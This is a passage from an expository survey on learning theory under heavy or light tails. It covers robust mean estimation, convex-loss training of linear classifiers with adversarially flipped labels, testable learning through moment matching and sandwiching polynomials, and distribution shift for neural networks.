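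The robust mean estimator needs a large sample, of size polynomial in d^m and 1/η, and its running time is (nd)^poly(m). For d = 100, d^m is 10⁸ at m = 4 and 10¹⁶ at m = 8. Ignoring constants, the error √m·η^(1−1/m) at η = 1% is 0.14 for m = 2, 0.06 for m = 4 and 0.05 for m = 8. At η = 0.01%, it is 0.014, 0.002 and 0.0009. Most of the improvement at 1% comes from moving from m = 2 to m = 4, but higher moments help more when corruption is rarer.

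There is evidence that efficient algorithms can't avoid this requirement. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that the statistical query algorithms described earlier need d^(Ω(m)) samples to reach error η^(1−1/m). Similar bounds hold for tests based on low-degree polynomials and for sum-of-squares algorithms. In the hard example, the variance of the genuine inputs is slightly too small in one hidden direction, by an amount of order η^(1−2/m). Outliers that move the mean by η^(1−1/m) add back variance of the same order.

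Diakonikolas and Kane report that even when the inputs are Gaussian with covariance I, statistical query algorithms need more than polynomial time to improve on an error of η√log(1/η), although an error of order η is statistically possible.

### Certificates for subexponential inputs

Talagrand's comparison fails for subexponential vectors, even when Laplace variables replace the Gaussian ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore left open whether subexponential distributions have dimension-free certificates, even for the fourth moment.

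*On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (Storozhenko, October 2026) settled the log-concave case by proving that every isotropic log-concave distribution has certificates with B = Cm for every even m, which matches the growth of subexponential moments. For log-concave inputs with unknown covariance, this gives an error of order mη^(1−1/m), measured in standard deviations, from (md/η)^(O(m)) samples.

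The fourth-moment certificate follows from an inequality that Brayden Letwin proved in *The KLS constant is $O(\log^{1/4} n)$* (2026). For isotropic log-concave x and any symmetric matrix M,

Var(xᵀMx) ≤ 8 Σ Mᵢⱼ².

The right side minus the left is a nonnegative quadratic form in the entries of M, and every such form is a sum of squares. Substituting Mᵢⱼ = vᵢvⱼ gives a certificate for E⟨x, v⟩⁴ ≤ 9‖v‖⁴. For higher moments, Storozhenko writes the distribution as an average of more concentrated log-concave distributions. Each of these is subgaussian, so it has certificates by the 2024 theorem. Letwin's inequality controls how much their means and covariances vary.

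A second approach became available the same month. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, proved that all isotropic log-concave distributions satisfy a Poincaré inequality with a universal constant. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, proved the inequality with constant 25. Kothari and Steinhardt's 2017 argument then gives dimension-free certificates.

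Neither route covers subexponential inputs in general. An equal mixture of two mean-zero Gaussians, with variances 1/2 and 3/2 in every direction, is isotropic and even subgaussian. But its squared length is near d/2 or 3d/2, so the variance of the squared length is about d²/4, which for large d exceeds the bound of 8d from Letwin's inequality with M = I. This mixture still has certificates because it is spherically symmetric. It remains open whether subexponential distributions without such structure have them.

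Under the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to detect small, poorly connected parts of a graph, no fixed number of moment bounds guarantees a dimension-free fourth-moment certificate, even if those moments grow no faster than a Gaussian's. Such a guarantee would have to use moments of ever higher order as the dimension d grows. This is consistent with the subgaussian theorem, which assumes bounds on moments of all orders.

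Without further structure, a bound on the m-th moment still gives a weaker certificate, which Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm*, proved is too large by a factor of at most d^(1/4−1/(2m)), up to constants. With m = 4, the error in estimating the mean is of order η^(3/4)d^(1/8), which is smaller than the √η error from the variance alone when η is below about 1/√d. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.01%, ignoring constants, the error is 0.003, compared with 0.01 from the variance alone and 0.001 from a dimension-free fourth-moment certificate.

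## Training a linear classifier with a convex loss when some labels are wrong

People usually fit a linear classifier by minimising a convex loss, which is far faster than polynomial regression. When some labels are wrong, the resulting classifier can be much worse than the best halfspace, and how much worse depends partly on the tails of the input distribution.

For a weight vector w, the margin of an example (x, y) is m = y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive if the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ matches the label. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m). Let u be the unit normal of the best halfspace through the origin, opt its error rate, and A the event that it mislabels an example. An adversary may choose which labels are wrong but can't change the inputs. We ignore sampling error and let w minimise the expected loss.

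### How a few distant points can reverse a classifier

Suppose 99% of the inputs are −1 or +1, equally often, and each has its own sign as its label. The rest are −r or r, labelled with the opposite sign. The classifier sign(x) errs on 1% of examples. If ℓ(m) is a convex loss with ℓ′(0) < 0, the slope of the expected loss at w = 0 is

ℓ′(0) E[yx] = ℓ′(0)(0.99 − 0.01r).

For r > 99 this slope is positive, so the minimum lies at a negative w and the trained classifier misclassifies 99% of examples. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) uses an example of this kind to show that no convex loss has a useful guarantee on general inputs, however small opt is. A convex loss on a misclassified point grows at least in proportion to the point's distance from the boundary, whereas the zero-one loss counts every error once.

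A margin limits the error that wrong labels can cause. If inputs have length at most 1 and some w of norm at most B gives a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of examples, then the hinge-loss minimiser misclassifies at most a fraction (B + 1)ν of examples, as Ben-David and colleagues proved. For B = 10 and ν = 1%, this bound is 11%. No convex loss can guarantee an error below half this bound, as long as that half is below 50%. The guarantee for the exponential loss exp(−m) worsens exponentially as B grows.

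Light tails also limit the damage. In one dimension, the minimiser has the correct sign if E[yx] is positive, and

E[yx] = E|x| − 2E[|x|·1_A].

If x has subexponential norm K, the rare-event lemma bounds the last term by 2K opt log(1 + 1/opt). The wrong labels therefore cannot reverse the classifier once opt is small compared with E|x|/K, up to a logarithmic factor. In higher dimensions, they tilt the classifier instead of reversing it.

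### A bound of order √opt

Frei and colleagues gave the first guarantee of this kind for gradient descent on the logistic loss. Every misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so the error of w is at most its expected loss divided by log 2. That expected loss is no larger than the expected loss of ρu for any ρ > 0, which has three sources:

- Mislabelled examples contribute at most opt + ρE[|⟨u, x⟩|·1_A], which is of order ρ opt log(1/opt) for subexponential inputs.
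- Correctly labelled examples within γ of the boundary contribute at most 2Uγ, if the density of ⟨u, x⟩ is at most U.
- The remaining examples contribute at most exp(−ργ).

Taking γ of order √opt and ρ of order log(1/opt)/√opt gives a total of order √opt, up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds for all isotropic log-concave input distributions. If no input lies within γ of the boundary, the middle term disappears and the error is of order opt/γ, again up to logarithmic factors.

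At opt = 0.0001, an error of √opt would be 1%, a hundred times the best possible. The argument can't give a better rate, because the expected loss of ρu is of order √opt or more. Increasing ρ raises the loss on mislabelled examples, and decreasing it raises the loss on examples near the boundary.

### From the loss to the angle

Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, obtained a better rate by bounding the angle φ between w and u. Let ρ be the norm of the minimiser w, and compare w with ρu. The logistic loss satisfies ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m. Using this identity, we can write the expected loss of w minus that of ρu as the sum of three terms:

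- Wrong labels: E[y⟨ρu − w, x⟩·1_A]. The vector ρu − w has length at most ρφ, so this term is at least −ρφT, where T is the largest value of E[|⟨v, x⟩|·1_A] over unit vectors v.
- Disagreement: the expectation of |⟨w, x⟩| over inputs that w and u classify differently. These inputs form two wedges of angle φ. Their probability is of order φ, and so is their typical distance from the boundary of w, so the term is at least cρφ² for some constant c.
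- Asymmetry: E ℓ(|⟨w, x⟩|) − E ℓ(ρ|⟨u, x⟩|). This is zero if the inputs are rotationally symmetric in the plane of u and w.

Since w is the minimiser, the sum is at most zero. When the asymmetry term vanishes, cρφ² ≤ ρφT, so φ ≤ T/c. The tail condition matters in the next step, where the rare-event lemma bounds T.

For standard Gaussian inputs, the disagreement term equals ρ(1 − cos φ)/√(2π), which gives φ ≤ 5.02T for small T. Two halfspaces at angle φ disagree on a fraction φ/π of the inputs, so w has error at most opt + 1.6T. For opt = 0.0001, the largest 0.01% of values of |Z| contribute T = 0.00041, so the error is at most 0.0008 in any dimension.

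For other inputs, Ji and colleagues impose regularity conditions on the density of every two-dimensional projection. The density must be at least some constant near the origin, be bounded above by an integrable function of the distance r from the origin, and change by at most κ(r) per radian as the direction varies. The asymmetry term is then at most of order C_κφ/ρ, where C_κ is the integral of κ over the relevant distances.

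This is small because ρ is large. Inputs within about 1/ρ of the boundary of w have substantial loss whatever their labels, so the expected loss of w is at least of order 1/ρ. But the minimum expected loss is at most of order √T, so ρ is at least of order 1/√T. Dividing the inequality by ρφ shows that asymmetry adds only about C_κT to the angle.

The logistic minimiser therefore has error of order (1 + C_κ)opt for bounded inputs and (1 + C_κ)opt log(1/opt) for subexponential inputs. If the density is Lipschitz, C_κ is at most of order log²(1/opt) in the subexponential case. Projected gradient descent achieves error of the same order, plus ε, with about d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

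The bound for bounded inputs is of order B·opt, where B is the largest length of an input. This looks better than the subexponential bound if B is treated as a constant, but B grows with the dimension. Under the density condition, every projection has at least a constant variance, so B must be at least of order √d, which is a factor of about 10 for d = 100. The logarithm in the subexponential bound is 9.2 at opt = 0.0001 and does not grow with d.

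### A matching limit for every convex loss

Choosing a different convex loss does not help in general. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) proves lower bounds for every convex loss that never increases with the margin. A slightly simplified version of its example has rotationally symmetric inputs in the plane. The label is the sign of the first coordinate within distance r₀ of the origin and the sign of the second coordinate beyond that. Predicting the sign of the first coordinate everywhere is wrong on only half of the points beyond r₀.

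Because the loss is convex, a point at distance r affects the slope of the loss by an amount at least roughly proportional to r. Rotating w towards the second axis therefore lowers the loss on the distant points at a rate of at least order E[‖x‖ given ‖x‖ ≥ r₀]·P(‖x‖ ≥ r₀). When w is at a small angle φ from the first axis, the same rotation raises the loss on the nearer points at a rate only proportional to φ. The minimiser's angle must therefore be at least of the order of that product, the same rare-event quantity as in the upper bound.

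The table gives the resulting orders, ignoring constants. Inputs with s-heavy tails have P(‖x‖ ≥ t) of order t^(−s) in the plane.

| Inputs | Order of the error | At opt = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bounded, with B constant | opt | 0.0001 |
| Gaussian | opt √log(1/opt) | 0.0003 |
| log-concave | opt log(1/opt) | 0.0009 |
| s-heavy tails, s = 3 | opt^(1 − 1/s) | 0.002 |

The last two rows give lower bounds for the worst distribution of each type. Gaussian inputs, for example, are log-concave but have a smaller error. The distributions in these lower bounds are all rotationally symmetric, so the angle argument also gives matching upper bounds for the logistic loss on them.

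### Why light tails are not enough

The asymmetry term can ruin the guarantee even when the inputs are bounded. Ji and colleagues constructed inputs in the plane, all within a distance of 2 from the origin, with the same variance in every direction. The best classifier is the sign of the first coordinate. The distribution has four parts:

- two small squares on the diagonal x₂ = −x₁, at distance 1 from the origin, with total probability opt and wrong labels;
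- two thin strips of width √opt and length 1, one just to the right of the upper vertical axis and one just to the left of the lower vertical axis;
- two squares on the horizontal axis, which equalise the variances;
- a uniform distribution on the unit disc, which has more than half of the total probability.

Only the first two squares have wrong labels. Without those wrong labels, increasing the norm of w would always lower the loss, and the loss on the strips would become negligible. The wrong labels keep the norm of w at order 1/√opt, so correctly labelled points within about √opt of the boundary, including those in the strips, still have a substantial loss.

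Tilting w upwards increases the margin in both strips. Their total probability is 2√opt, so the tilt lowers the loss there at a rate of order √opt. It also raises the loss on the disc, at a rate proportional to the angle. The two rates are equal at an angle of order √opt.

The theorem gives an error of at least √opt/(60π) for opt ≤ 0.01. This constant is so small that the bound exceeds opt only when opt is below about 0.00003. As opt approaches zero, minimising the expected loss gives an error of about 0.27√opt, which is much larger than the bound. At opt = 0.0001 that is 0.003, or 27 times opt. The √opt guarantee of Frei and colleagues therefore has the right order under their assumptions.

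This example violates the smoothness condition because the density jumps at the edges of the strips. Blurring the edges over an angle of √opt would make C_κ of order 1/√opt, so the bound (1 + C_κ)opt would again be of order √opt.

### Adding a second convex step

Ji and colleagues also remove the smoothness condition by using the loss max(0, −m), a version of the hinge loss that is zero for every correctly classified example. It satisfies the same identity ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m, and its asymmetry term is always zero. But w = 0 also has zero loss, so minimising the loss directly is useless. Requiring ‖w‖ ≥ 1 would exclude that solution but make the problem non-convex.

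Their algorithm solves this in two steps:

- Run projected gradient descent on the logistic loss to find a unit vector v whose angle to u is at most of order √opt, up to a logarithm and the target accuracy.
- Run stochastic gradient descent on the loss max(0, −m), starting from v and keeping ⟨w, v⟩ ≥ 1 throughout.

The constraint in the second step is convex and forces w to have norm at least 1. It also allows a multiple of u with norm only slightly above 1, because v is already close to u. The angle argument then gives an error of O(opt) + ε for bounded inputs when B is constant, and O(opt log(1/opt)) + ε for subexponential inputs. The algorithm needs about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee is for the best iterate, so the learner still has to select one, for example by using a separate test set.

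Earlier algorithms had removed the logarithm but took more steps. The 2013 paper *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* gives an algorithm that minimises a rescaled hinge loss within narrower and narrower bands around the current boundary, which limits the influence of distant points. The algorithm reaches error of order opt + ε on isotropic log-concave inputs. Ji and colleagues left open whether a small, fixed number of convex steps can reach the same error.

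### Bounded losses and heavier tails

Diakonikolas and colleagues instead replaced the convex loss with

1/(1 + exp(m/(σ‖w‖))),

a smooth version of the zero-one loss. It never exceeds 1, and its slope is close to zero far from the boundary, so distant mislabelled points have almost no effect. The loss is not convex, but if σ is a large enough multiple of opt, every point where the gradient nearly vanishes is at an angle of order σ from u or −u. Trying several values of σ and testing the results gives an error of order opt + ε with about d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithms.

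This guarantee holds even for densities that decay only polynomially, provided that their two-dimensional projections satisfy conditions like those above. However, the constants in the proof are so large that, for Gaussian inputs, the bound on the angle is about six billion times opt, which is vacuous even at opt = 0.0001. The theorem therefore doesn't show that this loss beats the logistic loss at realistic error rates.

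*Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, November 2026) extends the order-opt guarantee to halfspaces that need not pass through the origin, for every log-concave input distribution with a density. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in d and 1/ε, and the learner works without being given the mean or covariance of the inputs.

If one class is rare, with probability p, restricting attention to a region where the classes are balanced can multiply the noise rate by about 1/p. Zheng showed that if a classifier is accurate enough on a suitable region, its disagreement with the best halfspace over the whole space is only about p times its disagreement on that region, which cancels the increase. Finding that region requires the mean and covariance of the rare class. Zheng estimates them from noisy labels with a sum-of-squares method,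 using the fourth-moment certificate that follows from Letwin's inequality. Finally, Zheng applies the same non-convex loss to the balanced problem.

### When the correct examples have a margin

The results so far allow inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary. When a margin separates the inputs from the boundary, a convex loss can tolerate many more wrong labels. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, considered inputs of length at most 1, with each class close to an isotropic log-concave distribution after rescaling. If the margin is at least a large constant times 1/√d, minimising the hinge loss gives a classifier with negligible error on clean data, even when an adversary flips a constant fraction of the labels.

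In high dimensions, the k inputs with flipped labels can't all point in the same direction, and their sum has length of order only k/√d, which limits their effect on the gradient. Most clean points also have nearly the same margin as many other clean points. If w misclassified one of these typical points, many clean examples would have a positive hinge loss, and their combined gradient would outweigh that of the flipped examples, so w could not be the minimiser.

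If the adversary can change the inputs too, Talwar's argument works only when the corrupted fraction is at most proportional to the margin, because the corrupted inputs can all point the same way. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, raised this limit back to a constant by reweighting the examples before minimising the hinge loss. The weights reduce how much corrupted examples can affect the gradient. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) adapts the method to halfspaces with few non-zero coefficients.

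## Checking the tail assumption from data

No finite sample can confirm that a distribution has light tails. Suppose we replace a standard Gaussian variable, with probability 1/(100n), by a huge number M. With probability at least 99%, a sample of n draws contains no M and looks exactly like a Gaussian sample. But by the exponential-square condition, the subgaussian norm is at least M/√log(200n). For n = 10,000 and M = 1,000,000, this is about 260,000, compared with 1.63 for the Gaussian. If we use a Cauchy variable instead of M, the norm is infinite.

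Testing for one particular distribution fails in the same way. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) gives an example of this kind. If 100n² points are drawn from a Gaussian, the uniform distribution on those points puts all its mass on a set to which the Gaussian assigns probability zero. Yet a sample of n points from this uniform distribution has no repeats with probability above 99%, and a sample without repeats is indistinguishable from a Gaussian sample.

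Such hidden inputs have little effect on classification error, because an event of probability 1/(100n) changes the error of any classifier by at most 1/(100n). A learner therefore needs to confirm only the consequences of the tail condition that the proof uses, not the condition itself.

### Testable learning

Held-out data alone can't show that an agnostic learner has worked, because opt, the error of the best halfspace, is unknown. If the learner's classifier errs on 30% of held-out examples, the best halfspace may also err on 30% because the labels are noisy. Or the best halfspace may err on 1%, and the learner failed because the inputs violated its assumption.

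Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed a model that deals with this. Fix a reference distribution for the inputs, such as the standard Gaussian. The algorithm receives labelled examples from an arbitrary distribution D and either rejects them or outputs a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier has error at most opt + ε, whatever D is.
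- Completeness: if the inputs follow the reference distribution, it accepts.

The second condition rules out an algorithm that always rejects. This model is called testable learning. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes that this model avoids the impossibility of directly testing whether a distribution is Gaussian, since the algorithm may accept non-Gaussian inputs as long as its classifier is good.

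Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's algorithm for halfspaces and Gaussian inputs runs in time d^Õ(1/ε⁴), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. It first discards examples with very large coordinates, because the moments of an unknown distribution may be infinite. It then compares the low-degree moments of the remaining data with those of a Gaussian.

### The moment-matching test

Gollakota and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. For a chosen degree r, their algorithm averages every monomial of degree at most r over the sample and rejects if any average differs from its reference value by more than a slack Δ. Otherwise it runs degree-r polynomial regression, as in the earlier section on noisy labels.

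Polynomial regression works if some polynomial p is close to the best classifier f on average over the inputs. Knowing that p is close to f under the reference distribution isn't enough, because |f − p| is not a polynomial and matching moments does not control its average. Gollakota and colleagues therefore require sandwiching polynomials, a pair with

p_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x, and E[p_up(x) − p_low(x)] ≤ ε under the reference distribution.

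The gap p_up − p_low is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. The gap is also at least |f − p_up| at every point, so if its average over the sample is small, p_up is a good approximation to f on the sample.

The coefficients determine how closely the moments must match. Suppose that the absolute values of the coefficients of a polynomial p add up to at most B. If each sample moment is within Δ of its reference value, then

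|(1/n) Σ p(xᵢ) − E p(x)| ≤ ΔB.

Applying this to both polynomials bounds the average gap on the sample by ε + 2ΔB, which equals 2ε when Δ = ε/(2B). Polynomial regression then has expected training error at most about opt + ε. As before, about d^r/ε² examples are enough to extend this guarantee to new data.

The soundness argument uses no tail condition on D. Light tails in the reference distribution keep sample moments close to their expectations, so the test accepts data drawn from that distribution. They also help keep the degree of the sandwiching polynomials low.

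### A worked example

Let f(x) be +1 if |⟨v, x⟩| ≥ 5 and −1 otherwise, for a unit vector v, and let the reference distribution be a standard Gaussian. The polynomials

p_low(x) = −1 and p_up(x) = −1 + 2⟨v, x⟩⁴/625

sandwich f. Since E⟨v, x⟩⁴ = 3, their average gap is 6/625, or about 0.01.

The constant term contributes no error, so B includes only the other terms. If v is a coordinate axis, B = 0.0032, and a slack of 3 adds only about 0.01 to the average gap. If v is the diagonal direction, the coefficients of the expanded fourth power add up to d², so B = 0.0032d². For d = 100 this is 32, and keeping the extra gap below 0.01 requires a slack of about 0.0003.

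The average of x₁⁴ over n Gaussian inputs has standard deviation √(96/n), so reducing it to 0.0003 takes about a billion inputs. For one direction fixed in advance, ten inputs would keep the typical error in the average gap below 0.01. The test needs far more inputs because it covers all directions at once and the bound ΔB assumes the errors in all the monomials add up with the worst possible signs.

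### How many examples the moments need

The next table gives the number of examples needed for the standard deviation of the r-th sample moment to equal 10% of the true moment. This number is 100(E X^(2r)/(E X^r)² − 1).

| Degree r | Gaussian | Laplace | Log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 200 | 500 | 5,400 |
| 4 | 1,100 | 6,900 | 890 million |
| 8 | 18,000 | 1.3 million | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| 12 | 290,000 | 270 million | 3 × 10⁶⁴ |

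Each extra degree in the test roughly doubles the required sample size for Gaussian inputs and quadruples it for Laplace inputs. For log-normal inputs, the required sample size grows on the order of exp(r²) with the degree r, so even data drawn from the assumed distribution would almost always fail a test of moderate degree.

All the monomials must settle together, with high confidence. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, handle this with an inequality of Marcinkiewicz and Zygmund. If Y₁, …, Y_n are independent copies of a centred variable Y, then for q ≥ 2

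E|(1/n) Σ Yᵢ|^q ≤ 2 (q/n)^(q/2) E|Y|^q.

Let Y be a centred monomial of degree r. For subexponential inputs, the moment of order t of each coordinate is at most (Ct)^t, so E|Y|^q is at most 2^q (Crq)^(rq) by Hölder's inequality. Markov's inequality then shows that

n ≥ 4e² q (Crq)^(2r)/Δ²

examples keep the error below Δ except with probability 2exp(−q). Taking q of order r log d + log(1/δ) covers every monomial. For subgaussian inputs, (Crq)^(2r) improves to (C²rq)^r. The subexponential condition is thus enough for this step. For fixed r and Δ, the dimension enters only through log d, but Δ itself usually has to shrink as d grows, as in the example above.

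### Tails and the degree of a sandwich

Gollakota and colleagues proved that a fixed number of halfspaces has sandwiching polynomials of degree Õ(ε^(−(1+g)/g)) if the reference distribution is anticoncentrated and strictly subexponential with tail exponent 1 + g. For Gaussian inputs (g = 1), the degree is Õ(1/ε²), which lowers the running time for one halfspace to d^Õ(1/ε²), matching the best known algorithm without a test. At g = 0.1, the degree is about 1/ε¹¹.

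Kane and colleagues had compared the characteristic functions of distributions whose low-degree moments agree exactly. Gollakota and colleagues let the moments up to degree r differ slightly, and expand both characteristic functions in a Taylor series. The matched moments make the early terms nearly cancel, and at frequency T the remainder is at most of order

(C r^(1/(1+g)) T)^r / r!.

This is small if T is below a constant times r^(g/(1+g)). If the two distributions agree up to frequency T, they give any halfspace the same probability to within about 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. A duality argument like the one in the earlier proof then converts this agreement into sandwiching polynomials, now with bounded coefficients. In the subexponential case, g = 0, T stays bounded however large r is, so the argument gives no useful bound.

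An exact calculation for one halfspace shows that the difficulty is real. Let f(x) = sign(x) on the real line. The gap p_up − p_low is never negative and is at least 2 at x = 0, where f jumps. By a classical result of Markov and Stieltjes, the smallest possible average gap for an even degree r is

2/(h₀(0)² + h₁(0)² + … + h_{r/2}(0)²),

where h_j is the polynomial of degree j in the orthonormal family for the input distribution. For a standard Gaussian this is about 3.5/√r. For the hyperbolic secant density, the earlier example with exponential tails, it is about 2π/(log r + 2).

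| Average gap | Degree, Gaussian inputs | Degree, hyperbolic secant inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 48 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 312 | 6 × 10¹² |
| 0.1 | 1,256 | 3 × 10²⁶ |

The hyperbolic secant distribution is log-concave and anticoncentrated, so it fails only the theorem's tail assumption. No sandwiching argument can give a degree that is polynomial in 1/ε for this distribution, although a different kind of test might still work. Even for Gaussian inputs, the degrees are far too large for practical use in high dimensions.

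### Many halfspaces

For classifiers that depend on k halfspaces, the bound of Gollakota and colleagues grows exponentially with k. In March 2026, Klivans and colleagues made the growth polynomial. For anticoncentrated, strictly subexponential inputs, their degree is

Õ((k^(5/2)/ε²)^(1+1/g)).

For Gaussian inputs and fixed ε, this is Õ(k⁵). For intersections of k halfspaces under a Gaussian, the degree was lowered further, from O(k⁶) to Õ(k³).

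Their construction first replaces f by a function f_up that lies above it and has bounded slope. f_up equals +1 wherever f does and falls to −1 within distance ρ of that region. The two functions differ only within ρ of the boundary of f, and therefore within ρ of one of the k hyperplanes. Anticoncentration bounds the probability that they differ by a constant times kρ, so choosing ρ of order ε/k makes the average difference at most of order ε.

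The next step approximates f_up by a polynomial p₁ to within ε inside a ball of radius R, in the k-dimensional subspace that matters. Outside the ball p₁ could fall below f_up, so the construction adds

p₂(x) = ε(2‖x‖/R)^(2m).

This term is at most ε when ‖x‖ ≤ R/2 and, for large enough m, exceeds 1 + |p₁| when ‖x‖ > R. The sum p₁ + p₂ + ε therefore lies above f everywhere. Its average outside the ball is small only if the tails decay fast enough to offset the growth of the two polynomials, so the proof uses strictly subexponential tails here. A symmetric construction gives p_low.

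The new bound is worse in some cases. For one halfspace and Gaussian inputs, its degree is of order 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for Gollakota and colleagues. If the older bound were exactly 2^k and the new one k⁵, the older one would be smaller for every k from 2 to 22.

### Rejecting harmless data

A moment test can reject data that would have caused no trouble. If one input in 10,000 has x₁ = 100, those inputs add 10,000 to the average of x₁⁴, which is 3 for a standard Gaussian. The test then rejects the data, although those inputs change any classifier's error by at most 0.0001.

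Tolerant testable learning requires the algorithm to accept whenever the input distribution is within total variation distance τ of the reference. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In return, the error may be as large as opt + τ + ε. Klivans and colleagues obtain the same degree bound for this version, but also assume that the reference distribution is hypercontractive, meaning that the high moments of any polynomial are bounded in terms of its average absolute value. Log-concave distributions have this property.

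For some classes, testing the distributional assumption makes learning much slower. A known algorithm learns convex sets under Gaussian inputs in time d^Õ(√d/ε⁴), but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any algorithm that also tests the Gaussian assumption needs time exponential in d.

Gollakota and colleagues trace this to the Rademacher complexity of the class. Let D be uniform over N points drawn from the reference distribution, each labelled at random. A learner with at most √N/100 examples almost certainly sees no repeats, so it must accept. It can't predict the random labels of unseen points, so its error is close to 50%. If some classifier in the class fits all N labels well, opt is much lower, and soundness fails. Convex sets can fit every labelling of exponentially many Gaussian points, but halfspaces cannot because their Rademacher complexity falls like √(d/N).

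### When the test inputs come from another distribution

The same idea helps when a learner trains on one distribution but must predict on another. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and either rejects or outputs a classifier with low error on the test distribution. It may not reject if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced this problem in 2024 and called it testable learning with distribution shift.

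The learner never sees test labels, so it needs the training and test labelling rules to be related. Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and test error that any one classifier in the class achieves. The goal is a test error of at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the smallest training error of any classifier in the class. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable, because the learner could not detect from unlabelled inputs that the test rule reversed every training label.

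Suppose that the learner fits a polynomial p to the training labels and checks that the training and test inputs have nearly equal moments up to degree 2r. The classifier f* lies between p_low and p_up everywhere, so on the test inputs

√E(p − f*)² ≤ √E(p − p_low)² + √E(p_up − p_low)².

Both expectations on the right are averages of polynomials of degree at most 2r, so they are nearly the same on the training inputs as on the test inputs. On the training inputs, p and f* are both close to the labels, so they are close to each other. The right side is therefore small on the test inputs too, and showing this requires no test labels. This version of the argument requires the average squared gap to be small, but later work showed that a small average gap is enough.

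Klivans and colleagues obtain the same degree bound here as for testable learning. They assume nothing about the test inputs but still need strictly subexponential tails for the training inputs.

In a stricter version, the learner can refuse individual test inputs but may refuse at most a fraction η of training inputs. Klivans and colleagues also cover this version for hypercontractive training distributions, but the error on accepted test inputs may be as large as a constant times λ/η, plus ε.

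### Neural networks under distribution shift

In 2025, Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks with real-valued outputs. They measure error by the square root of the expected squared error. The table shows running times for training inputs in the unit ball and for subgaussian ones. Labels lie between −M and M, the network has k units in its first hidden layer, and the other network parameters are bounded by constants. The notation poly means some fixed polynomial.

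| Network | Inputs in the unit ball | Subgaussian inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one hidden layer of sigmoids | poly(d, M, 1/ε) | d^poly(k log(M/ε)) |
| single ReLU | poly(d, M) · 2^O(1/ε) | d^poly(log(M)/ε) |
| sigmoids, depth t | poly(d, M) · 2^O(log^(t−1)(1/ε)) | d^poly(k log(M) log^(t−1)(1/ε)) |
| any 1-Lipschitz activations, depth t | poly(d, M) · 2^Õ(k^(3/2) 2^(t−1)/ε) | d^poly(k 2^(t−1) log(M)/ε) |

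In the first column the exponent of d is fixed, whereas in the second it grows as ε shrinks. Bounded inputs allow the algorithm to use a kernel, a function K(x, z) that gives the inner product of two long lists of monomials without computing the lists. The algorithm draws reference inputs from both distributions and describes each new input by its kernel values with them. It then forms the matrices Φ and Φ′, the averages of the outer products of these descriptions over fresh training and test inputs, and rejects if

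aᵀΦ′a > (1 + ρ) aᵀΦa for some vector a,

where ρ is a small threshold. Finding the worst a is an eigenvalue problem. If the test passes, any two functions built from these kernel values that are close on the training inputs are also close on the test inputs. The algorithm also rejects if any test input lies outside the ball. The bounded case needs a hypercontractive training distribution as well, so that the test accepts when there is no shift.

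For unbounded inputs, the kernel descriptions would be about as long as the full list of monomials, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues match moments directly. Their theorem covers all strictly subexponential training distributions with 0 < g ≤ 1. If a polynomial of degree ℓ approximates the network inside a suitable ball, the running time is about d^s, where s = (ℓ log(M/ε))^O(1/g). The training inputs don't need to be anticoncentrated, because the networks have bounded slope and no jump at a boundary.

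The two columns of the table treat scale differently. Isotropic inputs have length about √d, so if we shrink them into the unit ball, the first-layer weights must be √d times larger to compute the same function. For general Lipschitz networks, the degree of the approximating polynomial grows in proportion to this factor, so √d appears in the exponent in the first column.

The labels also need an assumption. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that a bound on any label moment of order above two can replace the cap M, and they prove that some such bound is necessary. The learner cannot check whether the test labels satisfy this bound.

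### What a passed test certifies

Passing a moment test shows that the sample has the moments the proof needs, but not that the distribution satisfies the tail assumption. The distribution with a hidden value M passes almost as often as the Gaussian, because 99% of its samples are Gaussian samples.

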